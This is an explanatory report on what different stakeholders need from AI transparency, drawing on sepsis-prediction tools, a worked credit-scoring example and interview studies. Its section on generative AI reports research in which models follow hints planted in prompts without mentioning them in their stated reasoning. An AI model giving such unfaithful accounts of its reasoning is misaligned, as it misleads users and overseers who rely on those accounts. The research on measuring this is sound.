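# What Patients, Clinicians, Regulators and Developers Require from AI Transparency

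## What AI transparency means and who asks for it

AI transparency means giving people relevant information about an AI system, such as whether an organisation uses one, what data went into it, how well it performs, where it fails, who oversees it, and why it produced a particular output. According to Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, no principle appears more often in AI ethics, yet there is little agreement about what transparency requires or whom it is for, partly because people who deal with the same system want to know different things about it.

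One example is Sepsis Watch, a tool built to warn of sepsis in the emergency department of Duke University's hospital in North Carolina. Sepsis is an abnormal inflammatory response to infection, and the leading cause of death among hospital inpatients in the United States. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), who helped to build the tool, describe it in *The Human Body is a Black Box*. Once an hour the software calculated each adult patient's risk of sepsis from the electronic health record. A nurse followed the scores on an iPad and, when a score passed 60%, phoned the emergency physician, who decided whether to treat. About one in five patients flagged at that threshold had sepsis.

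An engineer examining a clinical AI tool wants to know what it has learned from the data, and especially whether it has learned the wrong thing. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors suspicions* (2024) reports that researchers in Michigan had this worry about the sepsis model made by Epic, a health-records company. They suspected that the records already encode doctors' own suspicions. If so, an alert adds little to what the doctors have already worked out.

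Nurses and physicians have to decide quickly whether a patient needs treatment now and how much weight to give an alert. An earlier warning system at Duke had fired more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of its notifications. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, an interview study with people who used Sepsis Watch, reports that its designers replaced a continuous risk score on the display with three coloured bands (low, medium and high). The nurses liked this display, although it gave them less information than the raw score.

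The hospital's management wants to know whether the tool works in its own wards. Epic had reported an accuracy of 76–83% for its sepsis model, measured as the chance that it scores a patient with sepsis above a patient without (a coin toss would get 50%). An outside validation found 63%, and Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* adds that staff would have to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one case. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Epic has since released a reworked version, but an average from the developer still wouldn't tell a cancer centre how well the model works for its own patients.

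A regulator has to decide whether a company may sell an AI system. In May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University and the company Bayesian Health. The agency judged the system "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*.

Patients may not know that the software exists. They might reasonably ask whether AI influenced the decision to treat them, whether a person checked it, and who is responsible for mistakes. Duke's team dealt with patients only indirectly, through an ethics review board and the trust patients already had in their clinicians. Sendak and colleagues concede that this would not be enough for a tool that interacted more directly with patients.

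### Transparency, explainability and debugging

*EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025), the European edition of the international standard on AI transparency, defines a system as transparent when stakeholders "receive relevant information about the system". A stakeholder is anyone who builds, buys, uses or oversees an AI system, or is affected by its outputs. The topics covered include labour practices, environmental impacts, recommended and precluded uses, the origin of the data, and test results. The table of contents has no heading for explanations of individual outputs.

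Explainability is narrower than transparency and refers to methods that give a human-readable account of why a model produced an output. The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles written with Canadian and British regulators, treats explainability as one aspect of transparency. It calls for communicating a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic "when available". The regulators evidently accept that a device can be useful without an explanation of its outputs.

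Interpretability has no settled meaning. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US standards agency NIST says that transparency answers what happened in a system, explainability answers how the system reached a decision, and interpretability answers why it did, including what the decision means to the user. Machine-learning researchers more often use "interpretability" for the study of a model's internal workings, which is close to NIST's definition of explainability.

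*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) examined who looks at explanations inside organisations. It found that explanations are used there mainly for model debugging, which means finding and fixing the causes of a model's errors.

Explanations of single outputs commonly take one of these forms:

- A **feature attribution** gives each input a share of the responsibility for an output. For a patient flagged for sepsis, it might assign most of the score to a fast heart rate and a little to age. The best-known kind, Shapley values, comes from game theory, where it is a way to divide a team's winnings among the players.
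- A **counterfactual explanation** is a statement of what would have had to be different for the output to change: with $5,000 more income, the applicant would have got the loan.
- An **influential training example** is a past case that did much to shape the output, such as an earlier driver whose record pushed up a new customer's insurance premium.

All of these concern one output at a time. A doctor could not learn from the feature attribution for a single patient that the model does badly in cancer centres. Duke's team supplied no explanations of outputs, because experts disagree about what counts as sepsis, the rules prescribe the same treatment whatever the cause, and the team doubted that clinicians could follow the relation between the model's inputs and its score. The information the team did supply is a fair sample of what else transparency covers.

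In a model card, a developer describes a model's purpose, data, test results and limits. A system card does the same for a whole product, including the software around the model. Duke's team documented its sepsis model on a single page titled "Model Facts", which borrowed from model cards and prescription drug labels. The team described what the model predicts (whether a patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within four hours) and how it scored in two tests on past patients. They also warned staff not to use the model in intensive care without further evaluation, and to stop using it if performance declined.

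The team gathered evidence of how the system performed on local patients and ran it silently for three months before launch. The team also submitted to a form of audit by people other than the system's builders. It registered a clinical trial with target outcomes fixed in advance, set up an external board to monitor safety, and openly discussed switching the system off if it brought no improvement.

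The design included human review because only a physician could diagnose. Elsewhere, people may have to ask for it. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention when a decision about them is fully automated, according to *What goes into an explanation?* by the ICO, the UK data protection regulator. To use that right, people need to know who is accountable at each stage and whom to contact for a review. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, calls this information a "responsibility explanation".

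Two other parts of transparency, disclosure and recourse, matter most to people outside the organisation. Disclosure means telling people that AI is or was used, for example with a label on a chatbot or a line in a letter. Recourse is a practical way for an affected person to change, correct or contest a decision. A counterfactual explanation can help with recourse only if it names something the person can change, which may include an applicant's income but not her age.

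### The stakeholder groups

*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) lists the groups that transparency research usually considers: developers, business decision-makers, end-users, regulators and auditors, and the people a system affects. The table applies a similar division to the sepsis tool and to a bank's lending model. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. An affected person is someone an organisation makes a decision about using an AI system, whether or not that person uses the system themselves.

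| Group | Sepsis tool | Lending model | What they have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Engineers who train the model | The bank's or supplier's data scientists | What to fix, and whether to release it |
| Deployers | The hospital | The bank | Whether to adopt it, and for what |
| Users | Nurses and physicians | Loan officers | Whether to follow a given output |
| Affected persons | Patients | Applicants | Whether to accept, correct or contest a decision |
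| Regulators and auditors | The FDA, the safety board | Financial supervisors, internal auditors | Whether to permit it or demand changes |

For users, the aim of transparency is appropriate reliance, which means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Trust alone is not enough, because a physician who trusts every alert will also act on the false ones.

The groups overlap. The FDA lists patients both among those who use medical devices and among those who receive care with them. A nurse who relies on Sepsis Watch at work may later come to the same emergency department as a patient, with a patient's questions. Liao and Vaughan give the example of a public figure who worries about how an AI search engine presents her life, and who is affected by it even if she has never used it.

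### What generative AI changes

Duke's sheet could name one purpose and the wards where the tool should not be used. A developer cannot do this for a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, because it predicts text and can summarise a medical record as easily as it can write a poem or software. A patient and a programmer may use the same model but need different warnings.

Several parties also shape what the model does. Liao and Vaughan describe an arrangement in which one company trains the base model, another adapts it with specialised data and builds it into a product, and the end-user steers it with written instructions. The company in the middle may have no access to the model's inner workings or training data, and the developer may update the model without giving details of what changed. A hospital that buys the product could find that no single supplier can explain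 an error. The roles also overlap. For example, a writer who tries out prompts to see what a model is good for is doing a little of a developer's job. Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, studied the views of 71 people along this chain. They conclude that anyone designing transparency should decide at the same time who needs information, what information they need and why.

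Language models also generate accounts of their own reasoning. Many produce a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that precedes the answer, and users can also ask for reasons afterwards. To a loan applicant, this may look like the plain-language explanation that a list of Shapley values does not provide. But the text may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what produced the answer. Researchers have tested faithfulness by planting a hint in the prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews such tests and reports that models frequently follow the hint without mentioning it in their stated reasoning. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives the example of a model that may answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X.

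A position paper, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), argues that such failures are to be expected because a model has no access to the processes that generate its output, and because asking for an explanation can change the answer. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* notes that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the task right. Still, an applicant reading one answer cannot tell whether the model needed the reasoning in her case.

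### What each kind of evidence can show

Interviews and observation are good ways to learn why people act as they do. Through 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation, an anthropologist at Duke found that nurses had started reading a patient's full chart before phoning the physician, because they expected questions. The designers had not planned this, so a questionnaire would probably have missed it. Interviews with a few dozen people at one hospital cannot show how common the habit is elsewhere.

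Surveys are needed to measure how common these demands are. Smith and colleagues asked 400 people how important they found 13 kinds of information about generative AI, and whether a tool they used offered each one. They then calculated what can be called the importance-availability gap, which is average importance on a scale of 0 to 100 minus the percentage of people who say they can get the information. If a feature scores 80 for importance and half the respondents have it, the gap is 30. The measure depends on what respondents know, and 121 of the 400 could not say whether independent audits were available. Importance ratings may not reflect firm views either. In a study at Geneva University Hospitals, *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), 25 of 29 respondents rated AI transparency important or very important, although 13 of the 29 had never encountered the concept before.

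*Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (Watson, Staples and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 30 clinicians saw a sepsis tool's display with and without a type of Shapley value. The clinicians read the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments, and all 30 preferred to have them. These results are in slight tension with Duke's decision to do without explanations, but they do not refute it, because the study measured comprehension and preference. A test of appropriate reliance would have to record whether clinicians made better decisions.

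The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and a company that withholds it risks a penalty. People have this right whether or not they would rank such information first in a survey, but the right is not evidence that the information helps them.

Audits of published information show what developers supply, which can be much less than they promise or the law requires. An audit of more than 32,000 model cards found the information in them uneven and often lacking. Even a complete card may not reach the people it could help. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 76% of people who build AI products knew of model cards, compared with 32% of end-users.

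## Theories of who needs which explanation

Two frameworks set out the main ways to predict who needs which explanation. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, start from what each group hopes an explanation will achieve. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, start from what a person knows and treat the person's needs as a separate question. Both teams complained that researchers kept inventing ways to explain models without asking who would use them, and that the results mostly suited other engineers. This fits what Bhatt and colleagues found inside firms.

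### Starting from what people want

Langer and colleagues use the usual five groups, from developers to regulators, but call affected persons "affected parties". They searched more than 100 publications and listed 29 purposes that explanations might serve. Developers want to check that a system works as intended. Deployers want to comply with the law and have their staff accept the system. Affected parties want fair treatment, and regulators want to determine who is to blame for a mistake.

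A method such as feature attribution serves any of these purposes in several steps. It produces information, which improves somebody's understanding, which in turn helps to fulfil the purpose. Laying out the steps makes it easier to find out why an explanation has failed. Suppose a bank adds explanations to its credit scores, but its loan officers still trust bad scores. The bank could ask the officers to predict the score of a new applicant. If they can't, they haven't understood the explanations, and a different format or method may help. If they can, better explanations probably won't solve the problem.

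An explanation can help a person judge whether a system is fair, but it does not make an unfair system fair. Better understanding can even work against what somebody wants. For example, a user who learns where a system fails may trust it less. Langer and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people who received extra information about an automated hiring system found it more transparent but less acceptable. That result might have pleased a regulator but not the employer.

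The list of 29 purposes is based on weak evidence, as its compilers admit. Most of the publications merely asserted that explanations would help, and when a publication did not specify who wanted what, the compilers usually relied on common sense. The list is therefore a better record of what researchers think people want than of what people actually want. It lists fairness, ethical conduct, informed consent and security as interests of affected parties, but does not include contesting a decision at all.

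### Starting from what people know

Suresh and colleagues object to sorting people by job, or along a scale from novice to expert. The label "model consumer", for example, covers both a doctor and a patient, who are likely to need different explanations. They propose describing people by three types of knowledge instead. Formal knowledge comes from long study, instrumental knowledge from working with tools, and personal knowledge from a person's own life and community. Each type can concern machine learning, or the field that the data come from, or the "milieu", meaning the physical and social surroundings.

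The table fills in this grid with examples from lending. The numbers are the team's counts of how many of 58 papers on interpretability described people with that kind of knowledge.

| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Knows the mathematics behind the model (15) | Can use the bank's modelling software (23) | Has a feel for which inputs cause trouble (2) |
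| Lending | Has studied credit risk (19) | Has worked with credit reports (17) | Has fallen behind on a loan (12) |
| Milieu | Has studied housing discrimination (4) | Uses AI products in daily life (10) | Knows why the neighbours move so often (13) |

Needs form the other half of the framework, on three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding the model and building trust in it. Below them come seven objectives:

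- debugging or improving a model
- complying with standards or regulations
- deciding what to do with an output
- justifying a decision
- finding out how an organisation uses one's data
- learning about the field
- contesting a decision

The lowest level has five tasks: judging whether one prediction is reliable, detecting mistaken or discriminatory behaviour, finding out what information the model uses, finding out how much each factor matters, and learning the model's strengths and limits. One task can serve several objectives. An applicant might look for discrimination to contest a refusal, while a loan officer might look for it to decide whether to follow the score.

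Debugging and justifying decisions each came up in 21 of the 58 papers, contesting a decision in seven, and finding out how one's data is used in six. The papers on the last two objectives mostly gave legal reasons why people need such information, and did not develop methods for providing it.

The two frameworks differ in how they would classify someone like a housing adviser who notices that a bank keeps refusing tenants on short leases. She does not build, use, buy or regulate the bank's scoring system, and the bank has made no decision about her. She does not clearly fit any of Langer and colleagues' five groups, though they allow that the list may not be exhaustive, and they list debugging as a concern of developers alone. Suresh and colleagues would say that she has personal knowledge of the milieu and wants to improve the model or contest its decisions. They argue that people in her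 position may notice errors sooner than developers, who rarely suffer the consequences.

Knowledge does not determine what a person is responsible for. Loan officers have the same duty to justify a refusal whether or not they have a degree in statistics. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) calls for a finer classification based on goals but keeps roles as "mindsets", each with its own constraints and form of accountability. A developer who checks a model during an audit takes on a different mindset for that job. This compromise seems more workable, because a designer can use people's roles to find out what they have to decide, and their knowledge to choose how to present the information.

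*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) summarises another list, from the technical standard IEEE P7001: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The list does not include developers. End users might want to ask a system why it did something, while certifiers need to know how its makers tested it.

Suresh and colleagues expect such groups to share many goals, since almost everyone wants to know whether a model is biased. Surveys can test this, but Smith and colleagues found few that compare the groups' needs for generative AI.

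### One refused loan, explained in two ways

An invented example shows how far the two commonest kinds of explanation meet these needs. A bank calculates a credit score as follows and lends to anyone who reaches 500:

Score = 300 + 4 × income in thousands + 20 × years at current address − 60 × missed payments

An applicant earns 30 thousand, has lived at her address for one year and has missed one payment. Her score is 300 + 120 + 20 − 60 = 380, so the bank refuses her. The average person in the bank's data earns 40 thousand, has lived at the same address for five years and has missed half a payment, which gives a score of 530.

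Shapley values divide the gap of 150 points among the three inputs. The value for input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, and *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the average score when the inputs in *S* take the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in the population. The term in square brackets is therefore how much the expected score changes when the applicant's value for *i* is learned after the values in *S*. That change may depend on the order in which the values are learned, so the formula averages over all possible orders. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

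With no information about the applicant, the expected score is 530. Learning that she has been at her address for one year lowers it by 80 points, to 450. If her income is learned first, the expected score falls to 490, and her time at the address then lowers it by the same 80 points, to 410. The order makes no difference because the score is a simple sum and the calculation treats the inputs as independent. Each attribution is the input's weight times the applicant's distance from the average for that input.

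| Input | Applicant | Average | Attribution | Single change that would suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 30 | 40 | −40 | Income of 60 |
| Years at address | 1 | 5 | −80 | Seven years |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −30 | None (clearing it gives 440) |

The attributions add up to −150, as they should, but they depend on two choices that the applicant would not see. One is the comparison group. If the bank compared her with people who had also moved a year ago, the attribution for her address would be zero, although the formula and her score would be the same. The other is treating the inputs as independent. If people who moved a year ago earned 35 thousand on average, learning her address first would also lower the bank's estimate of her income. The expected score would drop by 100 points instead of 80, and part of the effect of low income would be attributed to her address.

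The last column of the table contains counterfactual explanations. A program that looks for the nearest one solves

$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{x'}\sum_{j}\frac{|x'_j-x_j|}{s_j}\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\ge 500$$

The program looks for the inputs *x′* that differ least from the applicant's inputs *x* and give a passing score *f*(*x′*). Income and years are measured in different units, so somebody has to choose the scales *s* used to compare them. Suppose the bank treats 15 thousand of income, four years at an address and one missed payment as equally big steps. Raising her income to 60 thousand then counts as two steps and staying at her address until the seventh year counts as one and a half, so the program reports the address. If the bank sets the income step at 25 thousand, the income change counts as only 1.2 steps and the program reports income instead. The applicant gets different advice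 even though the formula for the score is the same.

### What the explanations leave open

The attribution of −80 gives the bank's engineer a useful lead. She may suspect that time at an address is a bad proxy for reliability and mainly picks out people who rent. The number measures how heavily that variable counted, but she needs other data to decide whether it should count. She could compare the repayment records of recent movers and long-term residents with similar incomes and numbers of missed payments. She could also refit the model without the variable and see whether its predictions get worse.

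The same number is less useful to the applicant. The counterfactuals are less helpful than they look, because she would have to double her income or wait six years. A combination of changes would be more realistic. If she stays for three more years and the missed payment drops off her record, she will score exactly 500 with no rise in income, but the list includes only single changes. If the missed payment was a mistake, she can ask the bank to correct it, but she will still be 60 points short. She would then have to contest the use of her address or ask for a person to reconsider, and neither explanation includes a contact.

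Suresh and colleagues object to counterfactuals on more political grounds. They consider a mortgage applicant from a redlined neighbourhood, where American lenders used to refuse loans because of the residents' race. Telling her that a higher income would have secured the loan puts the burden of change on her rather than on the lender's rules. Evidence that the model discriminates might be more useful to her. This is a good reason to offer more than counterfactuals, although an applicant who needs a loan next year may still want to know what would get her one. Langer and colleagues report that people are more likely to want reasons after a bad outcome. In one study they cite, explanations affected people's judgements of a result's fairness only when the result was unexpected.

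The loan officer wants to know whether the score is reliable for people who have moved recently. Neither explanation shows this, because the bank can calculate both without knowing whether anyone repaid a loan. The bank could produce equally exact attributions for a formula with randomly chosen weights. The officer needs to compare how often recent movers and long-term residents with the same score repaid their loans. Even that comparison would be incomplete, because the bank has repayment records only for people it lent to.

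A regulator may ask whether the bank refuses creditworthy people in one group more often than in another. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 people who would have repaid, and the bank refuses 300 of them in the first group and 120 in the second. The refusal rates are 30% and 12%, so a creditworthy person in the first group is two and a half times as likely to be refused. Each of the 420 people refused could receive a correct attribution and a correct counterfactual without anyone noticing the difference in refusal rates.

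Langer and colleagues suggest that affected people will often need explanations of single outputs and that regulators may need "global" explanations, which describe how a model behaves overall. However, the whole model in this example is one line of arithmetic. The regulator could have a perfect global explanation of it and still not know the two refusal rates, because those depend on who applies and who repays. To estimate them, the regulator needs to know which group people belong to and have some evidence about refused applicants, perhaps from their loans with other lenders.

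*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) defines a system as transparent to people in a given role to the degree that its structure contains answers to their legitimate questions, meaning those that arise from their rights, duties and responsibilities. The paper develops this definition using an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before deployment. A candidate who asks why she was rejected is asking about the selection criteria, the competing candidates and the recruiters' choices as well as the algorithm.

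The definition also covers cases where different organisations hold parts of the answer. If a supplier has the credit formula and the bank has the repayment records, the loan officer's question may have an answer that she cannot get. If nobody recorded when borrowers moved, the question has no answer, and no explanation method can supply one. Brännström and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether people would understand the answers, which is the central step for Langer and colleagues. The two approaches are complementary, because an answer must exist before anyone can make it clear.

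### Generative AI and agents

Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in Context*, propose using language models to write explanations for different audiences. Their framework has a technical layer, a layer designed around the user, and a social layer for the wider public. They see the social layer as the main use for generated text. An engineer could then receive the attributions as a table, and an applicant could receive the same attributions as a letter. But the letter can't provide more evidence about recent movers than the attributions do, and it may not represent the attributions faithfully.

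AI agents need a different kind of explanation because they carry out a task in many steps and use other software. The explanation has to cover the sequence of actions, the tools and the changing situation, according to *From Features to Actions* (2026). Suppose the bank's agent reads payslips, looks up credit records and calculates the score, but misreads an income of 60 thousand as 30 thousand. The attribution of −40 for income would correctly explain the score but would not reveal the error. With the right income, the applicant would have scored 500 and got her loan. Someone would need a record of what the agent read to find the mistake.

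Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, find that people who oversee AI in companies want such records. They interviewed 10 practitioners and surveyed 370 executives, 76.1% of whom rated audit trails of an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical. 80.2% gave the same rating to safeguards that automatically block an agent when it violates a policy. Almost all the interviewees wanted to begin with an inventory of which agents exist and who owns them. They also asked for "agent cards", which would list an agent's owner, its tools, the other agents it interacts with and its degree of autonomy, and give evidence that it can reach only the data it needs. A healthcare manager explained that an agent often has the same access rights as the person who created it, so a colleague with no right to see patient records could obtain them through that person's agent.

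Both authors work for Credo AI, an AI governance company, so they have a commercial interest in this finding. Their respondents also managed AI, and patients or loan applicants might ask for something else. Even users may not benefit from a full record. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) describes the step-by-step display in ChatGPT's agent mode, which lists more actions than users can review and may make them less willing to supervise the agent. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes a wider conflict between the formal records that regulators and auditors need and the simplicity that end-users want, so one log is unlikely to serve both groups.

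### Does seeing inside a system give anyone power over it?

All these frameworks concern how to supply suitable information. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) question the assumption that people who can see how a system works can also govern it. They describe ten limits of transparency, and several apply to the bank. If it published its formula, everyone would see that a year at the same address is worth 20 points. But if nobody can make the bank change this, publication may only make people more cynical. Their example is data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, whose business has so far withstood calls for transparency.

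An organisation can also release so much material that nobody finds the important part. Transparency relies on individuals to find information, interpret it and act on it, but not all of them have the time and skill. Even complete access may not lead to understanding. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers could inspect everything but could not say exactly where the fault lay. A system that keeps learning may also have changed by the time anyone has examined it.

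Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the people and institutions around the code as well as the code itself. At the bank, this would include finding out who chose the address as an input, who can overrule a score, and what happens when an applicant complains.

One reply is that information may be necessary even if it is not enough. Langer and colleagues say that knowing whether a system is fair often provides the basis for making it fairer, and Ananny and Crawford themselves accept that holding a system to account may require access to its code. The bank example supports both sides. The regulator has no case without the figures of 300 and 120, but anyone can get those by counting outcomes, without looking inside the model, and the regulator still needs the power to order a change. The objection is weakest for the engineer, because she can remove the address from the formula herself.

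*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) gives a second reply, based on the draft of the EU's AI Act. It argues that researchers in explainable AI tend to treat transparency as an end in itself, while European law treats it as a means to ends such as accountability and the ability to contest a decision. On this reading, Ananny and Crawford's criticism applies to how technical researchers think about transparency, not to legal duties of transparency. But the law may have the same weakness in practice. The paper cites legal scholars who warn that a right to an explanation could allow poor automated decisions to continue as long as the people affected receive some explanation, even one they cannot use to challenge the result.

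A third reply comes from *Transparent to whom*, which argues that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience to receive the information. A single applicant who learns that her address lowered her score by 80 points probably can't get the bank to change anything. A consumer organisation that collected several hundred such letters could show that the bank was lowering the scores of people who had recently moved, and would have a better chance of getting a regulator or a newspaper to investigate.

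## Interviews inside organisations that build and use AI

A framework can predict who should need an explanation, but researchers have to ask the people who build and use the models to find out who gets one. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty of these people, from some thirty organisations, and published the results in January 2020. Their study is best read as history because it came out almost three years before ChatGPT. The models it covered scored loans, monitored drivers' faces and flagged malicious reviews.

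### What data scientists wanted explanations for

About twenty of the interviewees were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Fiddler Labs, which sells such tools, led these interviews. It asked what the teams struggled with and whether explanations would help. Their answers came down to four needs: debugging, monitoring, transparency and audit.

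Most of them struggled with debugging. They wanted to know why a model did badly on certain cases, what extra data to collect and which inputs to drop. One suspected that a model with 60 inputs might do just as well with five, but did not know how to measure each input's contribution when the inputs affect each other.

Monitoring starts once a model is in use. Several data scientists worried that incoming data would drift from the training data. One organisation could measure how far each input had drifted but could not connect this with how much the model relied on that input.

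Interviewees used "transparency" to mean giving reasons to people outside the team. One company wanted to show customers the grounds for its underwriting decisions, and another had to respond to complaints. Financial firms needed explanations for audits, since their internal risk and legal teams have to review every model. Explanations could help reviewers notice when a tiny change in an input causes a suspiciously large change in the output.

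Only one of these needs, transparency, has much to do with affected persons. The data scientists could have met the other three without explaining anything to people outside their organisation.

### Who received the explanations

The other thirty or so interviewees, from about twenty organisations, described explanations already in use. Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples.

| Field | What the model was for | Type of explanation | Who received it |
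|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Predicting loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers |
| Insurance | Assessing risk | Feature attribution | Risk analysts |
| Content moderation | Finding malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators |
| Finance | Distributing cash | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Facial recognition | Detecting smiles | Feature attribution | Engineers |
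| Content moderation | Telling positive posts from negative ones | Feature attribution | Engineers who test quality |
| Healthcare | Access to Medicare | Counterfactual | Engineers |
| Content moderation | Detecting objects in images | Smallest change that fools the model | Engineers who test quality |

Engineers received five of the eight explanations, and staff who act on a model's output received three. The last column lists no borrowers, drivers or patients. These are only eight selected examples, but the rest of the interviews followed the same pattern. Engineers and data scientists were the main audience, and they mostly used explanations to check a model before release.

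The organisations also judged explanations by engineering criteria. For the loan model, the criterion was "completeness", which means that the attributions add up to the right total, as the −150 points did in the credit example. All the criteria listed for the eight uses are mathematical properties like this one, and none measures whether a loan officer understood an attribution or made a better decision because of it.

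It made sense for engineers to be the first audience for explanations, because they can use one that looks wrong to improve the model. One company built software to read drivers' expressions and used heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered most to the model. The heatmaps showed that a detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people who smile also raise their cheeks. This tells an engineer what to fix, but a driver would learn only that the product was odd. The method was of limited use even to the engineers, who had 100 million video frames and found no sensible way to average the heatmaps.

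### Why explanations did not reach affected people

One firm in the study helped financial institutions explain their credit models. Data scientists trained a model until it was accurate enough, then risk analysts stress-tested it and checked the Shapley values to see whether it relied on the same inputs as a human would. Loan officers could look at the attributions and overrule the score, and customer support staff could use them when someone asked about a decision. The firm did not show applicants the explanations themselves, but it hoped to do so one day.

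The explanation it had prepared for them was not very useful anyway. It gave a percentage, along the lines of "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Like the −80 points for address in the credit example, this gives an applicant little to act on.

Many organisations also wanted an expert to approve an explanation before anyone else saw it, and the explanations often conflicted with the experts' judgement. When that happens, the model may have learned a false pattern, the explanation method may have described the model badly, or the expert may be wrong. An organisation has good reason to withhold the explanation until it knows which. But a faithful explanation of a bad model will also look wrong to an expert, so staff who reject explanations for looking strange may discard the most important ones, those that reveal a model's faults.

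One insurer wanted to show customers which past drivers had most affected their premiums. It chose influence functions, which estimate how much the model's error on a new driver would change if a given past driver had counted for slightly more in training. This requires a very large calculation of how all the model's internal settings interact, and the insurer could not do it fast enough to answer customers.

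When the insurer let the slow calculation finish, it found a bigger problem than speed. Many of the most influential drivers were outliers. A driver with a very unusual record can affect the model enough to change everybody's premium. A customer who wanted to see how the company priced drivers like her would have seen people quite unlike her, and other customers would have seen many of the same people.

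Other methods were slow too. Each added input doubles the work of computing exact Shapley values, because the formula includes every possible group of inputs. With 60 inputs there are more than a billion billion groups, so organisations use approximations.

Counterfactuals are easier for the public to understand, and a healthcare organisation hoped to use them to help applicants to Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. The software would flag errors in an application and show how to correct them. But such programs can suggest changes that nobody could make, and existing ones often made crude approximations or returned the nearest past case with the opposite result. This organisation used past data to guide the search and let experts rule out impossible changes. Its engineers also averaged how far applications had to change before the result flipped, and used that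 distance to compare the robustness of different models.

Three organisations raised privacy concerns. An outsider with enough explanations may be able to copy a model or learn about the people in its training data. The insurer's method is a clear example, since the explanation for one customer consists of other customers' records.

Finally, many organisations had not worked out why they wanted explanations. One research scientist said senior people had strongly promoted explainability, and sometimes it became a box to tick. Bhatt and colleagues advised organisations to ask each group what it needs to know to understand, trust or contest a prediction, and to find out whether people will only read the explanation or will use it to correct the model.

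Better software can do something about speed, and perhaps about impossible counterfactuals. It can't decide for an organisation what an explanation is for.

### What volunteers from member organisations can reveal

Most of the organisations that already used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice in AI and with which three of the researchers were affiliated. Organisations that join such a body and agree to an interview are probably keener on transparency than most. If even they could not get explanations to the public, less interested companies are unlikely to have managed it. But the interviews cannot show what share of companies explain their decisions, or whether feature attribution was as dominant elsewhere.

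The study could also have missed reasons that did reach people, because the interviewers asked about new technical methods such as counterfactuals and feature attribution. American lenders have to give reasons when they refuse credit, and a bank that sent these in standard letters might not have thought to mention them. The evidence therefore does not show that refused applicants were told nothing.

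About a third of the interviewees in this group were executives, and about half were research scientists or engineers. The rest were professors who talked about their consulting work. When these interviewees say what customers want, they are guessing, though their guesses may be well informed.

### How well engineers read explanations

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether data scientists understood the output of interpretability tools. The researchers hid faults in a dataset and watched 11 data scientists look for them. The data came from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. In one of the six problems, the researchers changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. This imitates a common way of filling in missing values, and it made the model's predictions jump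 at 38.

Each participant had a tool that charted how the inputs affected the predictions. Some tools used Shapley values, and others used a model simple enough to plot one input at a time. Four of the 11 participants noticed something wrong with age, and only one noticed that three labels for federal employees meant the same thing. On average the participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. They still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at age 38, wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and then decided that it made sense.

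A survey of 197 data scientists gave similar results. Depending on the chart, between 2% and 6% could accurately say what its score axis represented. About half saw doctored charts that swapped the names of the most and least important inputs. These respondents had less confidence in the model, but they were no less willing to deploy it and no more likely to voice suspicions about it. Overall, about two-thirds of respondents leaned towards deployment.

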